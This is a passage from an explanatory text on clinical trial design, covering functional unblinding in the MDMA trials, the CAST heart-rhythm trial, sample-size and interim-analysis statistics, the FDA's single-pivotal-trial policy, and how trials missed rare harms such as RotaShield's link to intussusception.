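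Blinding can fail even when the pills look identical, because people can tell from the effects whether they got the drug. This is called functional unblinding, and psychedelic drugs are an extreme case. Lykos Therapeutics asked the FDA to approve MDMA (ecstasy) combined with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Its two Phase III trials compared MDMA plus therapy with placebo plus the same therapy. The first had 90 participants, according to Reason's *Advocates of MDMA-Assisted Psychotherapy Complain That the FDA Moved the Goalposts* (2025). In the second, 94% of the people on MDMA and 75% of those on placebo correctly guessed their treatment.

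In June 2024, FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that Lykos had not shown its MDMA treatment for PTSD to be effective, and 10 to 1 that the treatment's benefits did not outweigh its risks, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug* (2024). Scientific American's *FDA’s Rejection of MDMA Psychotherapy for Trauma Draws Criticism from Psychedelic Experts* reports that one of the advisers' main worries was that nobody could separate the effect of MDMA from the effect of knowing one had taken it. In August, FDA refused approval and asked for another Phase III trial.

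Lykos replied that functional unblinding was very unlikely to explain the whole benefit, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA therapy, asks for another Phase III trial*. Correct guesses don't prove that unblinding caused the benefit, because people who improve may conclude from their improvement that they had the drug. But unblinding can inflate the difference between the groups, because people who realize they are on MDMA expect to get better, and people who realize they are on placebo may be disappointed and do worse.

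The refusal letter that FDA published in September 2025 identified three problems that ruled out approval of MDMA, as Psychedelic Alpha's *Unpacking FDA’s MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos* explains. Failed blinding was not one of them, although many people assume it was the reason. First, the company had told staff not to record "positive" effects such as euphoria as adverse events, though FDA needs those records to judge whether people might abuse the drug. Second, the company had too little evidence that the benefit lasts. Third, there was selection bias, which HCPLive (2025) links to participants who had taken MDMA before. People who already like a drug may be more willing to join its trial and may expect more from it, so this problem overlaps with unblinding.

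One way around the problem is to give the control group a low dose of the same drug, so that everyone knows they are taking it but not how much. Compass Pathways, a British company, did this in a Phase II trial of psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, in 233 people with depression that other drugs had not relieved. After three weeks, patients on 25 mg had improved by 6.6 points more than patients on 1 mg, on a 60-point scale. Patients on 10 mg had improved by only 2.5 points more, a difference that could have been due to chance. Since 10 mg also has noticeable effects, this is weak evidence that the benefit of 25 mg did not come only from patients noticing the drug, but people can still tell 25 mg from 1 mg. In the company's first Phase III trial, which compared 25 mg with placebo in 258 people, the advantage after six weeks was 3.6 points. Its second was designed to compare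 25, 10 and 1 mg again.

### How much the safeguards matter

Researchers can estimate the value of a safeguard by collecting many trials of the same treatments and comparing those that used it with those that didn't. In 1995 Kenneth Schulz and colleagues did this for 250 trials in pregnancy and childbirth. They measured benefit with the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a bad outcome in the treated group by the odds in the control group. Trials that didn't conceal assignment adequately exaggerated the benefit by 41% on average, compared with trials that did. For example, a treatment that really reduced a complication from 20% of patients to 17% would seem to reduce it to about 11%. Trials that weren't double-blind exaggerated the benefit by 17%, compared with those that were.

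The MetaBLIND study, published in 2020, looked at blinding in 1,153 trials and found no average difference in estimated treatment effects between trials with and without it. That held for blinding patients, the staff who treated them and the people who assessed the outcome.

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Schulz's largest figure is for concealment, which MetaBLIND was not designed to test. Poor concealment can let healthier patients into one arm, which distorts any outcome, including death. Knowing the assignment afterwards changes a result only if it affects what patients report, how staff treat them or how assessors judge them.

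MetaBLIND's estimates are also imprecise. For patient-reported outcomes, its range ran from a 39% exaggeration in unblinded trials to a 34% understatement, so it doesn't rule out a bias as large as the 17% Schulz found. An average can hide biases that cancel out. In some trials unblinded patients report too much benefit, while in others doctors give control patients extra care, which shrinks the difference between the groups. And blinding fails in some trials that claim it, as it did in the MDMA trials, so trials classed as blinded are a poor standard of comparison.

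Both studies also share a weakness with the drug comparison at the start of this section: nobody assigned trials at random to use good or bad methods. Trials with poor concealment tend to be small and careless in other ways, so some of Schulz's 41% probably comes from those faults. A much larger 2012 analysis of nearly 2,000 trials, by Jelena Savović and colleagues, found an average exaggeration of about 7% for poor or unclear concealment.

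A few trials avoid this weakness because blinded and unblinded assessors rated the same patients. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and his colleagues collected 21 of them and found that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 36% on average, as measured by odds ratios. This is the best evidence that blinding assessors matters. The figure doesn't apply to deaths, because the trials mostly used outcomes that depend on judgment.

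Concealment takes almost no effort or money, so every trial should include it. Blinding can be expensive or impossible, and it matters most when the outcome depends on a patient's report or an assessor's judgment, as it does in PTSD. Lykos used assessors who didn't know the assignments, but the assessors scored what the patients told them, and most of the patients had correctly guessed their own assignment.

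## Endpoints, statistical error and trial size

A properly randomized and blinded trial can still give the wrong answer if the sponsor measures the wrong thing, enrolls too few patients, or makes so many comparisons that one succeeds by chance. The sponsor therefore names the primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded, in the protocol before the first patient enrolls.

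### What to measure

In its revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), FDA prefers clinical endpoints where they are feasible. These reflect how a patient feels, functions or survives. Death is the clearest of them, but in many diseases few patients die during a trial, so a trial that counts only deaths has to be very large or very long.

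A composite endpoint counts a patient as soon as any one of several events happens, such as a heart attack, a stroke or death from heart disease. Counting more events makes a smaller trial possible, but the combined figure can hide what the drug does, so readers also need the figures for each event. Suppose the share of patients who die, have a heart attack or enter the hospital with chest pain falls from 15% to 12%. That drop could come entirely from fewer hospital stays, even while deaths rise from 2% to 2.5%.

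A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that investigators use in place of an outcome patients feel, such as a stroke. Surrogates often change sooner than clinical outcomes, and doctors can measure many of them precisely. Blood pressure is a good surrogate because trials of several kinds of drug have found that lowering it prevents strokes. FDA wants evidence that a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients, not just that patients with worse readings tend to do worse. For accelerated approval, the surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict the drug's effect on patients.

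### The heart-rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so cardiologists in the 1980s reasoned that suppressing the beats would save lives. The drugs encainide and flecainide did this very well, and doctors were already prescribing both, but nobody had run a trial large enough to find out whether patients who took them lived longer.

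The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra heartbeats largely disappeared. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. This design favored the drugs, since everyone in the comparison had already responded well on the surrogate.

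In April 1989 the data monitoring committee called for an end to this part of the trial. Echt and colleagues published the full results in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it.

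The extra beats were probably largely a sign of heart damage, so suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs also seem to have caused other, more dangerous rhythms. Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice, because they saw the heart tracing improve and would attribute a death some months after a heart attack to the heart attack.

### Why the endpoint comes first

Fixing the endpoint in advance stops a sponsor from choosing whichever outcome happened to look best. If a drug does nothing, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. With 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows such a benefit is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

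The BioSpace opinion piece *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design* describes a recent example, the lung cancer drug ivonescimab. In the HARMONi trial, the drug lengthened progression-free survival, the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, but the planned test of overall survival fell short of significance. The sponsor, Summit Therapeutics, then relied on survival analyses it had devised afterwards. The FDA treated these as exploratory, rejected the application and recommended a new trial. Its other objections included the drug's toxicity and the fact that 93% of the events behind the progression result had occurred in China.

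### How many patients

Chance can lead researchers to conclude that a drug works when it doesn't (a type I error) or to miss a real effect (a type II error). Sponsors usually limit type I errors with a two-sided 5% test, so an inert drug has a 2.5% chance of looking helpful and a 2.5% chance of looking harmful. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and sponsors usually aim for 80% or 90%.

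The number of patients follows from these choices and from the smallest effect that the sponsor considers worth detecting. When the endpoint is something that either happens to a patient or doesn't, a standard formula is

patients per arm = (1.96 + z)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of control patients who have the event, and p₂ is the share expected to have it on the drug. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and z is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

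If 10% of control patients will have a heart attack during the trial and the sponsor hopes the drug will cut this to 8%, the term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636. Dividing this by 0.02² (0.0004) gives 409. Multiplying 409 by 7.85 gives about 3,210 patients per arm for 80% power, and 90% power requires about 4,300. In the smaller trial, the investigators would expect 321 heart attacks in the control arm and 257 in the drug arm, a difference of 64 among 6,420 patients.

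| Heart attacks, control arm and drug arm | Per arm, 80% power | Per arm, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 8% | 3,210 | 4,300 |
| 10% and 9% | 13,500 | 18,100 |
| 10% and 8.5% | 5,850 | 7,830 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 35,000 | 46,900 |

Halving the effect, as in the second row, roughly quadruples the size of the trial, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The third row shows the original trial if a quarter of the patients on the drug stop taking it immediately and the sponsor still counts them in their assigned group. The last row has the same relative benefit as the first, a fifth fewer heart attacks, but in people at much lower risk, so it needs more patients. This is why sponsors like to enroll patients who are likely to have the event and to use composite endpoints.

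A sponsor may be tempted to assume a large effect because it makes the trial cheaper. If the drug really cuts heart attacks from 10% to 9%, the trial with 3,210 patients per arm has only about a 28% chance of success. In a very large trial, with 50,000 patients per arm, even a fall from 10% to 9.6% would be statistically significant, and someone would have to decide whether four fewer heart attacks per 1,000 patients justify the side effects and the price. Under FDA's draft, a small benefit may not be enough for approval, but it can be if it prevents deaths or permanent damage.

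### Looking at the results early

A drug being tested may be killing patients, as happened in CAST, so an independent committee, usually called a data monitoring committee, checks the results at planned intervals during the trial while the patients, doctors and sponsor stay blinded. These checks are called interim analyses. The committee can recommend stopping the trial for harm, for overwhelming benefit, or because it has little chance of succeeding.

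Testing the data repeatedly during a trial raises the risk of a false positive. Early on, when few events have occurred, the difference between the arms fluctuates widely, and a sponsor that can stop at any moment will sometimes stop when the difference is large by chance. If the committee tests an inert drug five times at evenly spaced points, each time with the ordinary 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%.

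Checking a trial's results more than once raises the risk of a false positive, so statisticians demand stronger evidence at each look to keep the total risk at 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts out extremely strict and relaxes at later looks.

| Look | Share of patients | p-value needed, Pocock | p-value needed, O'Brien–Fleming |
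|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

At the first look in the heart trial, with 642 patients per arm and about 64 heart attacks among the controls, O'Brien and Fleming's rule would allow the trial to stop for benefit only if the drug arm had about 23 or fewer. Sponsors mostly prefer this rule because its final test is nearly the ordinary one, and keeping 80% power takes only about 3% more patients, compared with 23% more under Pocock's rule. Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end under it fails if the final p-value is 0.03.

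A trial that stops early for benefit also tends to exaggerate the effect, as successful small trials do, and it provides less information about side effects. Most committees require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, since researchers don't need to prove beyond doubt that a drug is dangerous before they stop giving it to volunteers.

### Several endpoints

Sponsors usually want to make more than one claim about a drug. Testing two independent endpoints at 5% each gives a nearly 10% chance of at least one false positive if the drug affects neither. The simplest remedy is to split the 5% between them, for instance 2.5% for each. In the heart trial, a 2.5% test would need about 3,890 patients per arm instead of 3,210.

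The other common remedy is to test the endpoints in an order fixed beforehand. The sponsor might test heart attacks first at the full 5%, and strokes only if the result for heart attacks is significant. If the drug does nothing, a false claim about strokes can only follow a false positive on heart attacks, so the total risk of a false claim stays at 5%. But if the first test fails, the sponsor can't claim an effect on strokes, however strong that result looks.

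Companies testing lung cancer drugs are choosing different primary endpoints. In its next ivonescimab trial, HARMONi-3, Summit changed progression-free survival from a secondary endpoint to a primary one, alongside overall survival, and has since reported success on progression-free survival in one group of patients. Merck made overall survival the only primary endpoint in two trials of another drug, and removed the interim analyses of benefit from one of them. Merck will probably wait longer for a result, but a positive one would be harder to dispute.

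### Estimands and adaptive designs

Even with a well-chosen endpoint, the question a trial is meant to answer can be unclear. In a diabetes trial, some patients' blood sugar will rise so high that doctors add another drug. The sponsor could compare all patients' blood sugar at the end, whether or not they took the extra drug, which shows what happens when doctors choose one treatment plan over the other. It could instead estimate what the levels would have been without the extra drug, or count needing the extra drug as a failure. These approaches can give quite different answers, each of which can be correct.

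The international guideline ICH E9(R1) therefore calls for sponsors to specify an *estimand*, a precise definition of the effect that the trial will estimate. It covers the treatments, the patients, the endpoint, the summary measure (such as a difference in averages), and how the analysis handles events such as an added drug. The intention-to-treat approach described in the previous section is one way of handling patients who stop their treatment.

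An adaptive design lets investigators change the trial partway through, under rules written in advance, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working or enrolling more patients. If heart attacks occurred in 7% of control patients instead of 10%, the heart trial would need about 4,720 patients per arm to detect the same one-fifth reduction. A statistician can detect the lower rate from both arms combined, without learning which arm is doing better, so enlarging the trial for this reason has little effect on the false-positive rate. Changes based on the difference between the arms raise that rate unless the analysis corrects for them.

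Regulators released E20, a draft international guideline on adaptive designs, in 2025. In its June 2026 draft, the FDA still referred sponsors to its own 2019 guidance, which suggests that E20 was not yet final.

### One pivotal trial or two

The FDA traditionally required two pivotal trials, but in 1997 Congress let it accept one plus "confirmatory evidence". In February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's center for vaccines and other biological products, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial would now be the default.

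They began with the best argument for two trials. If companies tested 10,000 inert drugs in one trial each, 2.5% of them, or 250, would falsely appear to work. Requiring a second successful trial would leave about 6. But they argued that companies no longer test inert substances. A sponsor today usually knows what its drug binds to and can show that blood markers and intermediate outcomes move as expected. They cited the leukemia drug imatinib, which FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts and which later produced a visible fall in national death rates. They also argued that two badly designed trials prove less than one good one, and that FDA's reviewers could examine a single trial more closely.

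Cost was another reason. Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, estimates that a second trial costs $50 million to $500 million and adds two to four years. Prasad and Makary kept the right to demand a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear, the endpoint is short-term or a surrogate, or the first trial has a flaw.

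Many specialists replied that FDA had been doing this for years. The consultancy AgencyIQ estimated that 66% of the new drugs approved by FDA's main drug center in 2024 relied on one trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study, and worried about what this meant for safety and effectiveness. Most cancer drugs already needed only one trial. The change would matter most for common conditions such as diabetes or high cholesterol, and Harpreet Singh, a former head of an FDA cancer division, doubted that one trial could show all the benefits and risks in populations that large.

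Others objected to how FDA introduced the policy. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, who asked which data the decision was based on and whether anyone else had been consulted. Richard Pazdur, who had led FDA's cancer center for many years, told The Wall Street Journal that the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Former commissioner Robert Califf found the listed criteria reasonable but thought a journal article was too short to explain them.

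### What a second trial adds

Whether one trial is enough depends heavily on how many of the drugs that reach pivotal trials work. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach them and 100 are effective. With 90% power, 90 of the effective drugs succeed in a single trial. About 22 of the 900 ineffective drugs, or 2.5%, also succeed by chance, so about one success in five is false. If the FDA requires two successful trials, 81 effective drugs pass and, on average, less than one ineffective drug does.

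| Drugs that really work | False successes, one trial | False successes, two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.7% | 0.08% |

With two trials, FDA would also turn away 19 effective drugs out of 100 instead of 10. If half of all candidates work, that is a large loss in exchange for removing a 2.7% error, and Prasad and Makary have a strong case. Their case is not strong if only one in ten works. Most drugs in Phase III have already done well in Phase II, so the true share is probably closer to half for many diseases. It is probably much lower for a disease such as Alzheimer's, where many drugs have failed.

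Their case also depends on how strong the confirmatory evidence is. An effective drug is 36 times as likely to succeed in a trial as a useless one (90% against 2.5%), so one success multiplies the odds that the drug works by 36. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 1, which means that 20% of successes are false, as the table shows. A second success would raise the odds to 144 to 1. If the sponsor instead has laboratory evidence that is three times as likely to turn up for an effective drug as for a useless one, the odds rise to 12 to 1 and about 8% of successes are false, so this evidence helps but can't replace a second trial.

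Evidence can also get counted twice. If good Phase II results and a plausible mechanism are the reason to give a drug an even chance of working before its pivotal trial, they can't raise the odds again as confirmation of the trial's result.

The extra evidence could also come from one larger trial. If a heart drug worked, two trials with 90% power would enroll 17,200 people in total, and both would succeed 81% of the time. One trial with the same 17,200 people, and a threshold strict enough to let through only 6 inert drugs in 10,000, would succeed about 91% of the time. Califf said the large heart trials he used to run essentially met the statistical standard of two trials.

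Two trials do help protect against errors not caused by chance. Investigators at one set of hospitals may handle the data badly while those at another do not. The protection is greatest when the trials differ, because two identical trials can share a flaw, such as the failed blinding in the MDMA program. FDA's draft gives the example of a diabetes drug tested once in people who only diet and exercise, and once in people already taking two or three other medicines.

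A one-trial rule could also let a sponsor run three trials of a useless drug and point to the best, raising its chance of a success from 2.5% to 7%. FDA therefore intends to weigh every relevant trial. Under the draft, a well-run trial that rules out a meaningful benefit can undermine a positive one unless there is a compelling explanation for the difference.

### The draft of June 2026

The revised draft offers two main routes to approval with a single trial. In the first, the sponsor adds strong confirmatory evidence, which FDA generally expects to come from other well-controlled trials, such as those that led to approval of the same drug for a later stage of the same cancer, or of similar drugs. In the second, the sponsor has only early-phase evidence to add, so the pivotal trial itself must be "highly persuasive". It should measure an outcome such as death or permanent damage, enroll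 a broad range of patients, lose track of very few of them, and give consistent results across secondary endpoints and subgroups.

FDA also warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may let through too many false successes when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial. A stricter threshold is the right response to the 20% of successes that are false in the table above. A threshold of 0.5% would cut that share to about 5% but require about 40% more patients. For rare or deadly diseases without good treatments, FDA may accept a looser threshold.

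Commentators disagree about whether the draft makes one trial the default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reads it that way and says FDA may now have to justify asking for a second. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA never explicitly endorses such a default. In AMR.Solutions' *FDA Substantial Effectiveness guidance and EMA evaluation of antifungal agents concept paper* (2026), the physician and drug developer John Rex says the draft clarifies the old principle without changing it. The text fits the more cautious readings better, because FDA's reviewers can still recommend a second trial, and a sponsor with one ordinary trial and some laboratory data would usually fall short of both routes.

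### Bayesian analysis

The calculation with prior odds above is a simple form of Bayesian reasoning. In January 2026, FDA issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods in trials themselves. The sponsor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely it considers each possible effect size before the trial. It then updates this distribution with the trial's data and might claim success if the resulting probability that the drug works exceeds, say, 97.5%.

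The choice of prior can decide the outcome. Suppose the heart trial, with 3,210 patients per arm, ends with heart attacks in 10% of the control arm and 8.6% of the drug arm. This result narrowly fails the conventional test. A Bayesian analysis with a prior that treats all effects as equally likely gives a 97.3% probability that the drug works, which also narrowly fails. With a prior based on an earlier study that suggested a reduction of 2 percentage points, give or take 1.5, the probability is 99.0%. A skeptical prior with the same spread, centered on no effect, gives 95.9%.

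Used well, such methods make a sponsor state how much weight it gives to earlier evidence, whereas the "confirmatory evidence" standard leaves that weight to judgment. But a sponsor that could choose its prior after seeing the data could turn almost any narrow failure into a success. FDA wants sponsors to agree with it on the prior and the criterion for success when the trial is designed.

### Where the policy stands

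Prasad left FDA at the end of April 2026 and Makary in May. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wrote to Congress that two of their other joint journal articles were not FDA policy, according to BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*. His letter did not name their article on one pivotal trial, but the same reasoning seems to apply to it, so the June draft is the best guide to what FDA wants.

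FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in late August, and comments on it closed on 22 September. The agency does not appear to have finalized it since. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Sara Brenner is to replace Diamantas, whose resignation takes effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Until FDA finalizes the draft, its formal guidance on the question is still the one from 1998.

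## Why trials miss rare and delayed harms

In the heart trial above, 3,210 people take the drug because the sponsor needs that many to show that it prevents heart attacks. Nobody chose the number with side effects in mind. A trial of this size reveals common side effects, but a harm that affects one person in 10,000 will probably not appear, and if it does, the investigators may not recognize that the drug caused it.

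### The chance of seeing a case

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a proportion p of the people who take it. Each person escapes with probability 1 − p. If one person's reaction has no bearing on another's, all n people on the drug escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the drug causes liver failure in 1 person in 1,000, the heart trial has a 1 − 0.999^3,210, or 96%, chance of including at least one case. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is only about 27%. At that lower rate, if a million people took the drug each year, about 100 of them would develop liver failure annually.

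The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of a harm that no one in a trial experienced. The limit is the highest rate that would still produce no cases at least 5% of the time, so investigators solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of the 3,210 people has liver failure, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 1 in 1,070. For a Phase I trial in which 30 volunteers came to no serious harm, the limit is about 1 in 10.

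### When the illness also occurs without the drug

The formula only gives the chance that a case happens. Doctors must also suspect the drug, which is hard if people who don't take it get the same illness.

Suppose an illness strikes 1 in 1,000 people during the trial anyway, and the drug doubles that to 2 in 1,000. The sample-size formula from the previous section gives

7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) ÷ 0.001² = about 23,500 people per arm

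for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. In the heart trial, the investigators would expect about three cases in the control arm and six in the drug arm, and the difference would reach statistical significance less than one time in five. A harmless drug would also give them little reason to relax, since nine cases split at least six to three against it about a quarter of the time by chance.

The liver failure in the first example and the extra illness in this one each affect one person in 1,000. But liver failure is so unusual in a healthy 40-year-old that two or three cases in the drug arm and none in the control arm would cause alarm. Doctors traced a wave of birth defects to thalidomide partly because babies with such shortened limbs had been extremely rare.

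A small rise in a common disease can hurt far more people than a rare side effect does and still go unnoticed. If a drug raises the rate of heart attacks from 10% to 10.5%, it harms five people in 1,000, but a trial would need about 57,800 people per arm to detect the increase. A doctor with 200 patients on the drug would see 21 heart attacks instead of 20. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before a placebo-controlled trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the company withdrew it.

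Investigators also can't treat every imbalance as a warning. If a large trial records 200 kinds of adverse event that are common enough to compare, about five of them will look significantly worse in the drug arm even if the drug is inert.

### Harms that take time

Most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a harm takes two years to develop, a six-month trial will miss it however many people take part. A total in patient-years can obscure this because it doesn't show how long each person took the drug. Six thousand people taking a drug for six months and 1,500 taking it for two years both add up to 3,000 patient-years, but the harm could appear only in the second group.

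The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out the minimum numbers that regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on for drugs that people will take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. Sponsors should treat about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline is still current, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

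| People on the drug | Highest plausible rate if nobody is harmed | Chance of a case if the rate is 1 in 100 | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one year) | 3% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 (six months) | 1% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 600 (six months) | 0.5% | Over 99% | 45% | 6% |
| 1,500 (any duration) | 0.2% | Over 99% | 78% | 14% |

A program that meets the minimum therefore has about a 10% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that appears only after six months and affects 1 patient in 1,000. The guideline justifies the 100 patients by the rule of three. If none of them has a serious reaction in a year, the one-year rate of such a reaction is unlikely to exceed 3%. The regulators knew of this limit and did not expect trials to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

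The main argument for accepting such small numbers is that most side effects first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months. But the regulators admitted that information about timing was incomplete, and that choosing 100 people for the one-year group was largely a matter of judgment. They also listed reasons to ask for more, such as when animal studies or similar drugs suggest a delayed harm, when the benefit may be small, or when the drug may be meant for healthy people, few of whom would get the disease without it.

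### RotaShield

Vaccines are the clearest example of a product for healthy people. Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in small children, used to put about 50,000 American children in the hospital and kill about 20 each year. It killed about 600,000 a year worldwide. These figures are from *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In August 1998 FDA licensed the first vaccine against the virus, Wyeth's RotaShield.

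RotaShield turned out to cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it. Almost all children recover with prompt treatment, though some need surgery. Without any vaccine, 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 3,000 infants have it in their first year, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*.

The trials had contained a hint of the danger, since five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 on placebo. But if vaccination made no difference, at least five of the six cases would still occur in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time. All five cases followed a second or third dose, while the risk later proved greatest after the first. The 10,054 infants had also received several different candidate vaccines, and only about 7,000 had received RotaShield. If RotaShield caused one extra case per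 10,000 infants, a group of 7,000 would have no extra cases about half the time.

Wyeth listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible side effect, and CDC's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring. By 7 July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases to VAERS, the government's reporting system for vaccines. CDC then estimated how many cases to expect by chance. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, so the weeks right after each dose added up to about 29,000 infant-years. At the usual rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, about 15 infants would have fallen ill in those weeks even without the vaccine. Only 12 of the reported cases had begun within a week of a dose.

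Those figures suggested the vaccine was harmless, but the true number of cases was probably higher, because doctors report only some of those they see. Also, 13 of the 15 reported cases had followed a first dose. At the health insurer Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times that in unvaccinated infants of similar age. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.7 to 50, because the insurer had found only three cases among its vaccinated infants. Data from Minnesota also suggested a higher rate after vaccination. The evidence was not conclusive, but the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination.

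Two larger investigations confirmed that the vaccine raised the risk, which was 20 to 30 times normal in the two weeks after the first dose. CDC estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. In October 1999 its advisers withdrew their recommendation of the vaccine, and Wyeth took it off the market.

Not everyone accepted the estimate. HealthDay's *Rotavirus Vaccine Danger Questioned* describes a study of ten states in which hospital admissions for intussusception fell slightly while RotaShield was in use. This is weak evidence that the vaccine was safe, because few infants received it. In CDC's investigations, fewer than 13% of infants had received any RotaShield, so one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants would have raised the total by only about 3% to 8%. Ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide an increase that small.

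### The trials of its successors

Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and decided to find out before licensing whether it carried the same risk. It planned to enroll at least 60,000 infants, half on placebo, and to add 10,000 at a time, up to 100,000, if the result was unclear (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008, *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*). New vaccines usually reach the market after tests in 5,000 to 10,000 people.

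With 60,000 infants, Merck expected only eight cases of intussusception in the weeks after vaccination if RotaTeq was harmless, so the trial could not prove that there was no risk. Merck instead set two conditions, which FDA's outside advisers approved. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk could be no higher than 10, which with eight cases meant no more than four in the vaccine arm. And at no point could the vaccine arm have significantly more cases than the placebo arm. As soon as a case was confirmed, the data monitoring committee learned which arm the infant was in and compared the running count with limits fixed beforehand. In simulations, a vaccine as dangerous as RotaShield reached those limits at least 85% of the time, and a harmless one 6% of the time.

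The trial ran for four years and enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Staff contacted the parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and lost track of fewer than 0.1% of the infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reported that six vaccinated infants and five on placebo had intussusception within 42 days of a dose. The relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. These results were good evidence that RotaTeq was much safer than RotaShield, but they were also compatible with a sixfold increase in risk.

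RotaTeq does appear to cause intussusception, and so does Rotarix, a rival vaccine that GlaxoSmithKline had also tested in more than 60,000 infants. Glass and Parashar, in *Rotavirus Vaccines* (2014), put the risk at roughly one to five cases per 100,000 infants and note that documenting it took more than seven years. About 14 infants per 100,000 would have had intussusception without the vaccine during the period that Merck planned to watch. Detecting five more cases per 100,000 by comparing the two arms would take about a million infants per arm.

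### Natalizumab

The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab (Tysabri) shows how a large trial program can miss a distinctive harm because the harm takes time to appear. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells attack the brain and spinal cord. Natalizumab is an antibody that keeps those cells from leaving the blood. NEJM Clinician reported that FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2004 based on one-year results from two Phase III trials. Katz, of FDA's neurology division, later counted five Phase III trials with about 4,000 patients. About 1,100 people with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more, 11 times the guideline's minimum.

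None of them had a known case of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), an often fatal brain infection caused by the JC virus. Many adults carry this virus without harm because their immune cells keep it in check. By the rule of three, no cases among 1,100 people meant that the risk in the first year was probably below 1 in 370, but this result gave almost no information about the risk in the third year.

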